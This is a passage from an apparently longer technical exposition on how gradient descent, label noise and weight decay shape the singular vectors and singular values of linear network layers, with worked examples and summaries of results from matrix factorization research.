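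Trained networks often have hidden representations that reflect their task, so Braun and colleagues asked what additional requirement could produce them. Neither accuracy on new data nor robustness to input noise can do so, because both depend only on the product $W_2 W_1$. Input noise adds an error proportional to $\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of that product.

Noise in the weights is different. A disturbance in $W_2$ acts on the hidden activity, so it does more damage when that activity is large, and $W_2$ amplifies a disturbance in $W_1$. With suitably scaled noise, the added error is proportional to

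$$\lVert W_1 X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert_F^2$$

plus a constant, where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. The weight settings that minimise this sum all have the same hidden activity, up to a rotation or reflection. If the inputs are white and the best-fitting map has the SVD $U S V^\top$, these settings are

$$W_1 = R\sqrt{S}\,V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{S}\,R^\top,$$

where $R$ is any matrix with perpendicular unit columns. The first layer's right singular vectors are then those of the map, as they are after training from Saxe and colleagues' special start.

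In the 2×2 example, the squared entries of both layers add up to 10 for the original setting and every rotated version of it, and to about 52 for the sheared setting. They all compute the same function, but a little noise in the weights does about five times as much damage in the sheared setting. Whitening matters here too, because with correlated inputs, the setting most robust to noise still determines how similar any two examples are in the hidden layer, but its first layer's singular vectors generally differ from those of the map.

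Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in the weights of a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that they had trained on MNIST. They altered the weights until the hidden activity formed a picture of two elephants, but the network still classified every training image as before. Rescaling hidden units or adding idle ones left the test error unchanged but made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

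Their theory describes which weight settings exist, regardless of which algorithm finds them. Robust settings also use no more weight than the function requires, and there is a reason to expect gradient descent to end near them if it starts from small weights.

### What gradient flow conserves

Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W_2 W_1$. By the chain rule, gradient flow changes the two layers according to

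$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = -W_2^\top G, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = -G\,W_1^\top.$$

The Gram matrices on the shared hidden side then change at exactly the same rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(W_1 W_1^\top\big) = -W_2^\top G\, W_1^\top - W_1 G^\top W_2 = \frac{d}{dt}\big(W_2^\top W_2\big).$$

Their difference, $D = W_1 W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$, therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. This is the matrix version of the rule that $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant for a single mode.

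The derivation doesn't require white inputs or a squared loss. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that the law holds for any two adjacent layers with no nonlinear function between them, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear. With a ReLU between the layers, gradient flow conserves only the squared length of each hidden unit's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights. Attention heads contain pairs of matrices with no nonlinear function between them, and Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, showed that gradient flow conserves $W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_V^\top - W_O^\top W_O$ in every head.

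The law does not determine a unique weight setting. For two 2×2 layers, Nguyen and Montúfar count four degrees of freedom in the matrix $A$ but only three in $D$, because $D$ is symmetric. Rotations of the hidden space account for the remaining degree of freedom, since no conserved quantity corresponds to them.

Nguyen and Montúfar also work out a task in which the network has to multiply its input by a constant. Take the constant to be 2, so that training ends with $W_2 W_1 = 2I$. If $p$ is an eigenvalue of $W_1 W_1^\top$ at the end, the matching eigenvalue of $W_2^\top W_2$ is $4/p$, and the conservation law requires

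$$p - \frac{4}{p} = \delta, \qquad p = \frac{\delta + \sqrt{\delta^2 + 16}}{2},$$

where $\delta$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of $D$. If the starting weights give $D$ the eigenvalues 3 and −3, then $p$ is 4 in one direction and 1 in the other. The first layer ends with singular values 2 and 1, and the second layer compensates with 1 and 2. Doubling treats every direction alike, but each layer has a strong mode and a weak one, with clearly separated singular values. On white inputs, nothing in the task distinguishes those directions, so the modes are a trace of the starting weights.

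### Balanced layers share the modes of the product

Adjacent layers are balanced if $D = 0$, meaning $W_l W_l^\top = W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$. The left singular vectors of one layer then match the right singular vectors of the next, and the two layers have the same nonzero singular values, so each mode of one layer feeds a single mode of the next. Because gradient flow conserves $D$, a network that starts balanced stays balanced.

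Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, used this to relate the first layer to the product $P$ of all the layers. For three layers, replacing each Gram matrix by its neighbour's gives

$$P^\top P = W_1^\top W_2^\top (W_3^\top W_3) W_2 W_1 = W_1^\top (W_2^\top W_2)^2\, W_1 = W_1^\top (W_1 W_1^\top)^2\, W_1 = (W_1^\top W_1)^3.$$

For $L$ layers, the same steps give $P^\top P = (W_1^\top W_1)^L$. The first layer therefore has the same right singular vectors as the whole map, and every layer's singular values are the $L$-th roots of the map's. For example, if a balanced four-layer network computes a map with singular values 16 and 1, each layer has singular values 2 and 1. Each layer preserves the order of the modes, but the first is only twice as strong as the second, compared with 16 times as strong in the whole map.

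Random starting weights are generally not exactly balanced. For example, a network with one output has a single row as its last matrix, so exact balance would require every layer to start with rank one, which random layers do not. If the starting weights are small, though, the difference $D$ is small compared with the weights the network eventually learns.

Du and colleagues illustrated this with a three-layer ReLU network, where the law still keeps the difference between the layers' total squared weights constant. In one run, the squared weights started at about 10 in the first layer and 1 in the second. After 10,000 steps they were 55.5 and 45.7, so the difference had barely changed but the ratio had fallen from about 10 to 1.2. With large starting weights, as in lazy training, the mismatch continues to dominate the layers' singular vectors. Without weight decay, which shrinks $D$, the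 mismatch remains.

### How finite steps and noisy batches break the law

Real training takes steps of finite size $\eta$. Let $g_1 = W_2^\top G$ and $g_2 = G W_1^\top$ be the gradients of the two layers on the current batch. After one step,

$$D_{\text{new}} = D + \eta^2 \big(g_1 g_1^\top - g_2^\top g_2\big).$$

The terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel, as they do in gradient flow, but the terms proportional to $\eta^2$ remain. If every step uses the whole dataset, these terms shrink as the gradients go to zero. With small batches and noisy targets, each batch's gradient stays nonzero even when the average over all batches goes to zero, so the changes in $D$ keep adding up.

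Marcotte and colleagues proved that if the average squared gradient stays bounded, the expected error in a conserved quantity grows at most in proportion to $\eta^2$ times the number of steps. If the step size shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps taken, the error stays bounded. They confirmed the dependence on $\eta^2$ in a small transformer and in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, though the ResNet-18 runs lasted only 50 steps. For a simplified version of Adam, they found no conserved quantity except when each layer is a single number.

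Nguyen and Montúfar followed a small transformer for longer. They trained the six-layer model to predict Shakespeare's text letter by letter, using 20,000 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay. They tracked the difference between the two Gram matrices and, as a control, their sum, which is not conserved. In the query and key matrices, the difference drifted much less than the sum. The same was mostly true of the value and output matrices, but in two of the six layers it held only for the first 5,000 steps. So even under plain gradient descent, the law is an approximation that can become less accurate over a long run.

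On average, $D$ keeps drifting until $g_1 g_1^\top$ and $g_2^\top g_2$ have the same mean. Noise can therefore push a network from one weight setting towards another that computes the same function, which may change the layers' singular values.

### Learning the identity function

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, isolated this effect in a task where there is almost nothing to learn. Their network is

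$$f(x) = (I + W_2)(I + W_1)\,x,$$

where the identity matrices stand for residual connections, which pass a layer's input along unchanged. The inputs are white, and each target is the input plus random noise, $y = x + \varepsilon$. The noise has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, scaled so that its variance averages 1 per coordinate. The best possible function is $f(x) = x$, and the network computes it if both weight matrices are zero.

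Zero weights are one of many solutions. If $M_1 = I + W_1$ and $M_2 = I + W_2$ are the effective layers, then any invertible $M_1$ gives a solution if $M_2 = M_1^{-1}$. All these solutions have the same population loss (the loss averaged over the whole data distribution), so gradient flow on that loss would stop at whichever one it reached first.

Stochastic gradient descent keeps moving after it reaches a solution. In the one-dimensional case, the solutions form the curve $m_1 m_2 = 1$. The weights quickly reach the curve, then drift slowly along it to $m_1 = m_2 = 1$ or $m_1 = m_2 = -1$. On the curve, the network's error on each example is just the noise $\varepsilon$, so the gradients for the two weights are $-2\varepsilon m_2 x$ and $-2\varepsilon m_1 x$. The sum of their squares averages $4(m_1^2 + m_2^2)$, which is smallest along the curve at those two points.

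To generalise this, Arditi and colleagues add a term to the loss. A finite step follows the gradient at its starting point in a straight line, while gradient flow would keep adjusting its direction along the way. To leading order, a step of size $\eta$ on a loss $\mathcal{L}$ matches gradient flow on a slightly different loss, $\mathcal{L} + \tfrac{\eta}{4}\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L} \rVert^2$. Applying this correction to each batch and averaging over batches gives

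$$F = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \ell_{\text{batch}} \rVert^2.$$

They call $F$ the entropic loss. Among the solutions of the identity task $\mathcal{L}$ is constant, so only the second term can distinguish them. In $d$ dimensions with batches of $B$ examples, this term equals

$$\frac{\eta d}{B}\Big[\operatorname{Tr}(M_1^\top M_1) + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma\,(M_1^\top M_1)^{-1}\big)\Big].$$

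The first trace comes from the gradients of the second layer, which grow with the activity that $M_1$ passes on. The second comes from the gradients of the first layer, because the noise in the targets reaches that layer through $M_2 = M_1^{-1}$. The term has its minimum where

$$M_1^\top M_1 = \Sigma^{1/2}.$$

### Label noise in the singular values

If the noise is equally strong in every direction, $\Sigma = I$ and the formula gives $M_1^\top M_1 = I$, so the first layer should be orthogonal. Arditi and colleagues trained 16-dimensional networks from 16 random starts, for two million steps each, and the layers ended up close to orthogonal. Most were not close to the identity, because the added term is the same for every rotation. Adding weight decay on $W_1$ and $W_2$ brought the layers close to the identity.

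If the noise is uneven, with variances $\lambda_i$ along its own axes, those axes become the right singular vectors of the first layer, and its singular values are

$$s_i = \lambda_i^{1/4}.$$

The second layer undoes this with singular values $\lambda_i^{-1/4}$. The exponent comes from minimising $a^2 + \lambda_i/a^2$ over the first-layer singular value $a$, which gives $a^4 = \lambda_i$. For example, two directions with noise variances 1.9 and 0.1 get first-layer singular values of 1.17 and 0.56. Balancing the two layers' average squared gradients gives the same law.

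The trained networks closely matched the prediction. Across nine combinations of step size and batch size, the Gram matrix of the first layer, averaged over the last quarter of training, differed from the prediction by between 0.5% and 4.8%. An identity layer would have differed by 58.5%. In a two-dimensional test, Arditi and colleagues lowered the noise variance in one direction to 0.0001. As predicted, one singular value of the first layer fell to near 0.1 and one of the second layer rose to near 10.

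The network only copies its input and treats every direction the same way, but an SVD of the first layer alone would return clearly ranked modes that look like features. The top mode is the direction in which the training labels were noisiest. Its singular vectors carry information about the data, and an analyst might recover them from several independent training runs, so reproducibility alone is not evidence that a singular vector is a feature of the computation. An SVD of the product of the layers would not mislead the analyst in this way, because the product is the identity and has no preferred singular vectors.

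Weight decay weakens the pattern without removing it. With a penalty of strength $\gamma$ on the squared entries of $W_1$ and $W_2$, and with $\kappa = \eta d / B$, the predicted singular value $a$ solves

$$(\gamma + \kappa)\,a^4 - \gamma a^3 + \gamma a - (\gamma + \kappa\lambda) = 0.$$

For a direction with noise variance 4, the solution is 1.41 without weight decay, 1.31 if $\gamma = \kappa$, and 1.11 if $\gamma = 10\kappa$. The solution approaches 1 as weight decay gets stronger but never reaches it at any finite strength. The trained networks matched these predictions too.

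### More layers, or more factors

In networks with more than two layers, the noise affects the spectrum of only the first and last layers. The first layer's singular values are proportional to $\lambda_i^{1/4}$ and the last layer's to $\lambda_i^{-1/4}$, while each layer in between is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. Arditi and colleagues confirmed this for three, four and five layers. So in theory, a middle layer has no preferred singular vectors either.

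They then changed only how they wrote the weights, replacing each $W_\ell$ with a product $A_\ell B_\ell$ of two trainable matrices. The network can still represent the same functions, but the gradient for each matrix now contains the other as a factor. If both are zero, every gradient is zero on every example, however noisy the labels are, so the added term is zero there and positive at every other solution.

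In the experiments, the factored and unfactored networks started with the same nonzero $W_\ell$ and trained without weight decay. Only the factored weights collapsed towards zero. Under even noise, the two residual branches of the factored network contributed 0.16% of the size of the input after training, compared with 91% in the unfactored network. Versions with ReLU units gave similar figures, 0.28% and 87%. The experiments show that the way a designer writes a matrix can change its spectrum after training, even if the network's function stays the same. The output-value product of an attention head is also a product of two trained matrices beside a residual connection, but the experiments did not include attention.

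Arditi and colleagues derive where the minimum of the entropic loss lies and find that trained networks end up near it in their main experiments, but they do not prove that stochastic gradient descent converges to it. In one further test, they made the inputs uneven as well as the noise and set the axes of the two at 45 degrees to each other. The first layer's Gram matrix then differed noticeably from the predicted one. Smaller steps did not remove the discrepancy, and it grew as the inputs and the noise became more uneven. In real datasets, the two sets of axes may not line up. The experiments also used fresh examples at every step, a constant step size and neither momentum nor Adam, so the fourth-root law can't simply be applied to the weights of a language model. It does provide a well-tested case in which a layer's singular vectors reflect something other than what the network computes.

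## When does gradient descent favour low-rank solutions?

With white inputs, the training data determine the map $W_2 W_1$ but not how the layers divide it. In many other cases, the data don't determine the map either. A network with more weights than its examples can determine can fit them exactly in many ways, and these solutions can have different singular vectors. Which solution training reaches depends on the algorithm and the starting weights as well as the data. Low-rank bias is the tendency of training to reach a solution with few large singular values when other solutions fit the data equally well.

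### Too few measurements

Researchers usually study this bias in a problem called matrix sensing. The task is to find an unknown matrix $M$ from $m$ numbers,

$$y_i = \langle A_i, M \rangle,$$

where the measurement matrices $A_i$ are known and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If each $A_i$ contains a single 1, each measurement reveals one entry of $M$. The task is then matrix completion, as in predicting how viewers would rate films they have not seen. With fewer measurements than unknown entries, infinitely many matrices $W$ can fit every measurement.

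Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, compared two ways of running gradient descent on such problems. Adjusting the entries of $W$ directly, starting from zero, leads to the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared entries, which need not have low rank. The second way is to write $W = UU^\top$, where $U$ is a square matrix, and adjust $U$. This form can represent any symmetric $W$ with no negative eigenvalues, whatever its rank. In one experiment, they took 300 random measurements of a symmetric 50×50 matrix of rank 2. Symmetric matrices of this size have 1,275 independent entries. Gradient descent on $U$, with small steps and a start near zero, came close to recovering the matrix, although the loss had no term favouring low rank.

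The solutions also had a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, as the starting weights and the step size shrink to zero, gradient descent reaches the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute ($A_i A_j = A_j A_i$) and starting weights proportional to the identity, assuming that training converges to an exact fit.

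Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of eigenvectors, and in the proof the solution inherits them. Its singular vectors therefore come from the choice of measurements. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank one and a single mode along $(2,1)$, and measure only the two diagonal entries. Gradient descent from a small multiple of the identity never creates an off-diagonal entry, so it ends at $\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$. The theorem holds, because every allowed matrix with this diagonal has nuclear norm 5. But the solution has rank two, and neither of its singular vectors is the one in $M$. A small nuclear norm therefore does not establish that singular vectors point along features, that singular values rank them, or that a network uses them.

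### How depth separates the singular values

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, tested the conjecture by completing random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 with products of two, three or four full-size matrices. They measured effective rank, a smooth count of how many singular values carry most of a matrix's weight:

$$\operatorname{erank}(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

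A matrix's effective rank is 2 if it has two equal nonzero singular values and no others, and 1 if it has only one nonzero singular value. When many entries were observed, factorizations of every depth recovered the true matrix, which was also the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. With few observed entries, gradient descent reached solutions with a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm fit, but a larger nuclear norm. This effect was stronger at depth three than at depth two, and depth four gave almost the same results as depth three.

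Balanced layers make the reason easy to derive. In a balanced network of depth $L$, a mode of strength $\sigma$ in the product has strength $a = \sigma^{1/L}$ in each layer. Let $g = -\langle \nabla \ell(W), u v^\top \rangle$ be the rate at which strengthening the mode $uv^\top$ would lower the loss $\ell$. By the chain rule, each layer's strength changes at the rate $a^{L-1} g$, so

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = L\,a^{L-1} \cdot a^{L-1} g = L\,\sigma^{\,2 - 2/L}\, g.$$

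Arora and colleagues proved this law for gradient flow with any analytic loss and a balanced start, even while the singular vectors are rotating. With a single matrix, the power of $\sigma$ is zero, so a mode's growth does not depend on its size. The power is 1 at depth two and 4/3 at depth three, and it approaches 2 as depth increases.

If $\sigma$ is far below its target $\mu$ in a fully observed matrix, $g$ is close to $\mu$. Growing from 0.0001 to 0.01 then takes $\ln(100)/2\mu \approx 2.3/\mu$ at depth two. At depth three it takes

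$$\frac{0.0001^{-1/3} - 0.01^{-1/3}}{\mu} \approx \frac{16.9}{\mu},$$

and at depth four $45/\mu$. These times follow from formulas that Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, derived for aligned modes. They compare networks at equal strength of the product, so each layer starts at 0.01 at depth two but at about 0.046 at depth three. The next hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, again takes $2.3/\mu$ at depth two but only $3.6/\mu$ at depth three. The extra layer delays a mode mainly while it is tiny.

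A delay that affected all modes equally would not lower the rank, but this one gives strong modes a lead over weak ones. Arora and colleagues worked this out for a single measurement. Let $A$ be diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and let $y = 2$. An exact fit needs $2w_1 + w_2 = 2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the diagonal entries of $W$. If the product starts at 0.0001 times the identity, gradient flow ends at:

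| Depth | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.9996 | 0.0007 | 1.006 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.0004 | 1.003 |

At depth three, the weaker mode could never pass 0.0008 in this problem, however large $y$ and the stronger mode became.

The same law makes singular values a doubtful ranking of importance. If $A$ is the identity and $y = 1$, both modes lower the loss equally well. When their singular values start at 0.0002 and 0.0001, they end at 0.67 and 0.33 at depth two, and at about 0.994 and 0.006 at depth three. At depth three, one mode therefore looks 160 times as important as the other only because it started twice as large.

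Arora and colleagues proved that once the singular vectors of the product matrix stop changing direction, they diagonalize the gradient, provided the singular values were distinct and nonzero at the start. The gradient is a sum of the measurement matrices weighted by the current errors, so the singular vectors reflect the data, but only through the measurements that were taken.

### One rank at a time

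*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) describes the whole path of training as a greedy algorithm. The algorithm starts at $W = 0$ and finds the rank-one piece that would lower the loss fastest, which is $uu^\top$, where $u$ is the top eigenvector of $-\nabla \ell(W)$. It adds a tiny amount of this piece and runs gradient descent until progress stalls. It repeats these steps until no further piece would lower the loss.

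For symmetric $W = UU^\top$ and a convex loss, Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization follows the first stage of this algorithm. The proof requires that the top eigenvalue of $-\nabla \ell(0)$ be positive and strictly larger than the next one, and that the initialization not be perpendicular to the top eigenvector. Later stages each need a similar gap, as well as technical conditions that they expect to hold in general but did not prove.

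Most of this concerns the path. The theorem fixes the end point only when the first stage already fits the data (and the path stays bounded), in which case gradient flow ends at that rank-one matrix. This was enough to refute the nuclear-norm conjecture. Consider completing

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & ? & 1 & 100 \\ ? & ? & 100 & ? \\ 1 & 100 & ? & ? \\ 100 & ? & ? & ? \end{pmatrix}.$$

The completion with the smallest nuclear norm has rank two and norm 400. Gradient flow from a very small initialization instead reaches $vv^\top$ with $v = (1, 100, 1, 100)$, which has rank one and nuclear norm 20,002. The last entry of the second row is 1 in the first completion and 10,000 in the second, and the observed entries don't determine which is correct.

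The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the lowest possible rank. In the earlier example with diagonal entries 4 and 1, it learns the 4, then the 1, and stops at rank two, although the rank-one matrix $M$ fits equally well.

In each stage, the algorithm picks the new direction that lowers the loss fastest at that point, so the order in which directions are learned is some evidence of how useful they are. The final singular vectors are weaker evidence of which directions were learned along the way, because every stage readjusts all the earlier pieces. For example, the singular vectors that fit the data best at rank one may change direction when a second piece is added.

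Li and colleagues also explain why depth makes the bias easier to see in practice. Suppose a rank-one solution exists and the product starts at $\alpha$ times the identity. At depth two, the leftover singular values are roughly $\alpha^{1 - \mu_2/\mu_1}$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two largest eigenvalues of $-\nabla \ell(0)$. At depth three or more, the leftover singular values are proportional to $\alpha$. In the one-measurement example above, $\mu_2/\mu_1$ is 1/2, so a two-layer network would need a starting scale about 200 times smaller to match the three-layer network's leftover of 0.0007.

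### When every norm grows

The nuclear norm is only one way to measure the size of a matrix, so another norm might still have explained the bias. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled this out with a 2×2 completion problem:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x \text{ unobserved}.$$

At $x = 0$, both singular values are 1 and the effective rank is 2. At $x = 10$, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 1.06. Minimizing any norm keeps $x$ bounded, while minimizing effective rank sends $x$ to infinity.

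If the layers start balanced, gradient flow never changes the sign of their product's determinant. Every exact fit has determinant −1, so a network that starts with a positive determinant can never reach an exact fit. The determinant stays positive only while $x\,w_{22} > w_{12} w_{21}$, so as $w_{12}$ and $w_{21}$ approach 1 and $w_{22}$ approaches 0, $x$ must grow beyond about $1/w_{22}$. By the time half the squared error has fallen to 0.00005, $x$ must be about 100 or more. Common random starts give a positive determinant half the time. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss converges to zero for two layers whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity, and $x$ grew in the same way in their experiments with deeper networks.

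This result supports describing the bias as one towards low rank, but it counts against reading singular values as measures of importance. When the loss falls by a factor of 100, the largest singular value must grow by a factor of at least about 10, even though the data are the same. The top left and right singular vectors also turn towards the first coordinate axis, which corresponds to the position of the only unobserved entry. If the observed zero is replaced by a small number $\epsilon$, the growth is less extreme, but $x$ may still have to reach about $1/|\epsilon|$.

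### A single direction in classification

Weights can also grow without bound in classification. In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) studied deep linear networks with a single output that sort examples into two classes. They assumed that some linear function separates the classes perfectly. Once a network separates the classes, scaling up its output always lowers the logistic loss, so the loss approaches zero only as the weights go to infinity.

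"Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks" proves that each layer, divided by its overall size, approaches a rank-one matrix, and that each layer's output direction aligns with the next layer's input direction. The theorem covers gradient flow, and gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps. The starting weights must not be a critical point, and their loss must be no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero.

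This follows from the conservation law for adjacent layers. The last layer is a single row, so it has only one mode, and the other layers can have additional modes only to the extent that the starting weights were unbalanced. In each layer, the squares of all singular values except the largest add up to at most a constant set by the starting weights. If this constant is 1 and the layer's squared entries add up to 100, the top mode accounts for at least 99% of the total. The top mode comes to dominate because it outgrows the others, which need not shrink.

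Ji and Telgarsky also showed that the first layer's top right singular vector approaches the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. This holds for the logistic and exponential losses and for almost all datasets whose nearest examples span the input space. Of the results in this section, this result gives the clearest support for both direction and causal use, because almost all of the output eventually passes through the top mode of every layer.

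But the direction depends on the task as a whole and may mix several features. Suppose the inputs measure redness and roundness, the positive examples are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the negative examples are $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The maximum-margin direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each feature.

Training may also stop long before getting close to this limit. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes that for a single-layer linear classifier, the distance to the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks as $1/\ln T$ after $T$ steps. At that rate, the distance after a million steps is still half of what it was after a thousand.

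### Low rank on the way to a full-rank solution

If the data include every entry of $M$, only one solution fits them exactly, so any low rank during training is temporary, as in the earlier two-mode example with whitened inputs. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives explicit time intervals in which the product is close to the best approximation of $M$ with a given rank.

Sabanayagam and Lucey found that gradient descent keeps the effective rank low mainly by delaying new modes, and is slow to remove modes that already exist. If the target for a mode is zero, shrinking it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 2.3 units of time with a single matrix, 45 at depth two and 111 at depth three. Depth therefore strengthens the bias toward low rank only if the unwanted modes start small. If they start large, they can persist for a long time unless something else, such as weight decay, removes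 them.

The order of the stages also depends on the training dynamics. *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (2026) compares gradient flow on $U$ with a flow that acts directly on $W$, using the same matrix problems. It reports that both raise the rank step by step when started near zero, but can activate the eigenvalues in different orders.

### When recovering a matrix recovers its features

In the planted-matrix experiments, success means that the whole learned matrix is close to the true one. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), which studies other optimizers on the same kind of task, points out that low effective rank is not enough, because a matrix far from the true one can also have low effective rank.

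Even if gradient descent recovers the true matrix exactly, the matrix's singular vectors match its features only if the features are orthogonal and differ in strength. The singular vectors mix features that aren't orthogonal, as in the first worked example of an SVD, and they aren't uniquely determined when orthogonal features are equally strong.

The true matrix also has to have low rank. In the one-measurement example, it could have been diagonal with entries 0.5 and 1, which satisfy $2w_1 + w_2 = 2$. The three-layer network would still return 0.9996 and 0.0007, fitting the data perfectly while almost eliminating the stronger of the two true modes.

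## What does weight decay do to singular vectors and singular values?

Plain gradient descent favours low rank only if it starts from small weights, and it preserves any mismatch between adjacent layers. Weight decay shrinks every weight throughout training, so it favours low rank even when the starting weights are larger. It also makes adjacent layers share their singular vectors even if they start out mismatched, which makes a single layer easier to interpret. However, it weakens every mode and can remove weak ones that reflect real structure in the data.

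### Erasing the starting imbalance

The simplest form of weight decay adds an L2 penalty, a multiple of the sum of squared weights, to the loss. For two adjacent layers, the total is

$$L(W_2 W_1) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\lVert W_1 \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert_F^2\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. If $G$ is again the gradient of $L$ with respect to the product, gradient flow gives

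$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = -W_2^\top G - \lambda W_1, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = -G\,W_1^\top - \lambda W_2.$$

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, used these equations to follow the difference $D = W_1 W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$, which stays constant without decay. The terms containing $G$ cancel as before. The decay terms add $-2\lambda$ times each Gram matrix to its own rate of change, so

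$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -2\lambda D, \qquad D(t) = e^{-2\lambda t}\,D(0).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the imbalance falls to 1% of its starting value by $t = 4.6$. Like the conservation law, this result applies to the query-key and output-value pairs in an attention head. Tansley and colleagues rely on it to relate the first layer's Gram matrix to the network's gradients when the weights start unbalanced.

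In the earlier task of doubling the input, the first layer ended with singular values 2 and 1 only because $D$ kept its starting eigenvalues, 3 and −3. Under weight decay, those eigenvalues go to zero and both layers end with the singular value $\sqrt{2 - \lambda}$ in every direction, so the ranking that came from the starting weights disappears.

With finite steps of size $\eta$, each update multiplies $D$ by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^2$ and adds $\eta^2(g_1 g_1^\top - g_2^\top g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two layers' gradients on the current batch. On average, $D$ then settles near

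$$\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}\big[g_1 g_1^\top - g_2^\top g_2\big]$$

instead of zero. Decay limits the drift that noisy batches cause but doesn't stop it, which fits the identity-learning experiments, where label noise left a trace in the singular values at every finite strength of decay. It can also be slow. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, reducing $D$ a hundredfold takes about 23,000 steps.

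### Two decayed factors and the nuclear norm

Suppose the two layers carry a mode with strengths $a$ and $b$, so that its strength in the product is $u = ab$. The penalty on it is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$, which is never less than $\lambda ab$ and equals it when $a = b$. The cheapest way to store the mode therefore costs $\lambda u$. For whole matrices,

$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert W_1 \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert_F^2\big) \;\ge\; \lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_*,$$

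where the right side is the product's nuclear norm. The two sides are equal when the layers are balanced.

Kobayashi and colleagues proved that the local minima of the L2-penalised loss are exactly the balanced factorizations of local minima of $L(W) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_*$, where the rank of $W$ is at most the width of the hidden layer. They also proved that the gap between the two losses shrinks exponentially during gradient flow if the weights stay bounded, so weight decay favours low rank long before training converges. Weight decay effectively adds the nuclear norm to the objective, whereas gradient descent without decay does not, in general, minimise that norm.

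Take a fully observed problem with white inputs, where the data have modes of strength 3, 1 and 0.2. Each mode contributes $\tfrac12(s - u)^2 + \lambda u$ to the penalised loss. The minimum is at $u = s - \lambda$ if that is positive, and at zero otherwise. A single weight matrix with the same L2 penalty instead learns $s/(1 + \lambda)$. For $\lambda = 0.5$, the solutions with the lowest penalised loss are:

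| Strength in the data | One matrix | Product of two | Product of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.5 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The single matrix keeps all three modes and their relative strengths. The two-layer network loses the weakest mode, and its strongest mode goes from three times to five times as strong as the second. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training two 5×5 matrices at several strengths of decay. The learned singular values fell linearly as $\lambda$ rose, until they reached zero.

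The last column follows from a more general result. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) explains that weight decay on $L$ linear factors amounts to a penalty on $\sum_i \sigma_i^{2/L}$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the product. As $L$ grows, each term with a nonzero singular value approaches 1, so the penalty approaches the rank of the product. Extra layers therefore make decay shrink large singular values less and small ones more.

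The weak mode in the two-layer network doesn't appear and then fade. If the layers are balanced, decay changes the logistic equation for a mode to

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - \lambda - u),$$

so a mode with $s = 0.2$ shrinks from the start. Such a mode can still be a real feature of the data. Suppose that some property occurs in 4% of inputs and raises one output by 1 whenever it is present. If the inputs are scaled so that every direction has a mean square of 1, this mode has strength $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$. The network ignores it, so the weights are an accurate record of what the network computes but an incomplete record of what the data contained.

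With white inputs, the surviving modes keep the singular vectors of the data. Correlated inputs remove that protection. In the earlier example of two inputs with correlation 0.5, minimising the squared error plus 0.5 times the nuclear norm gives

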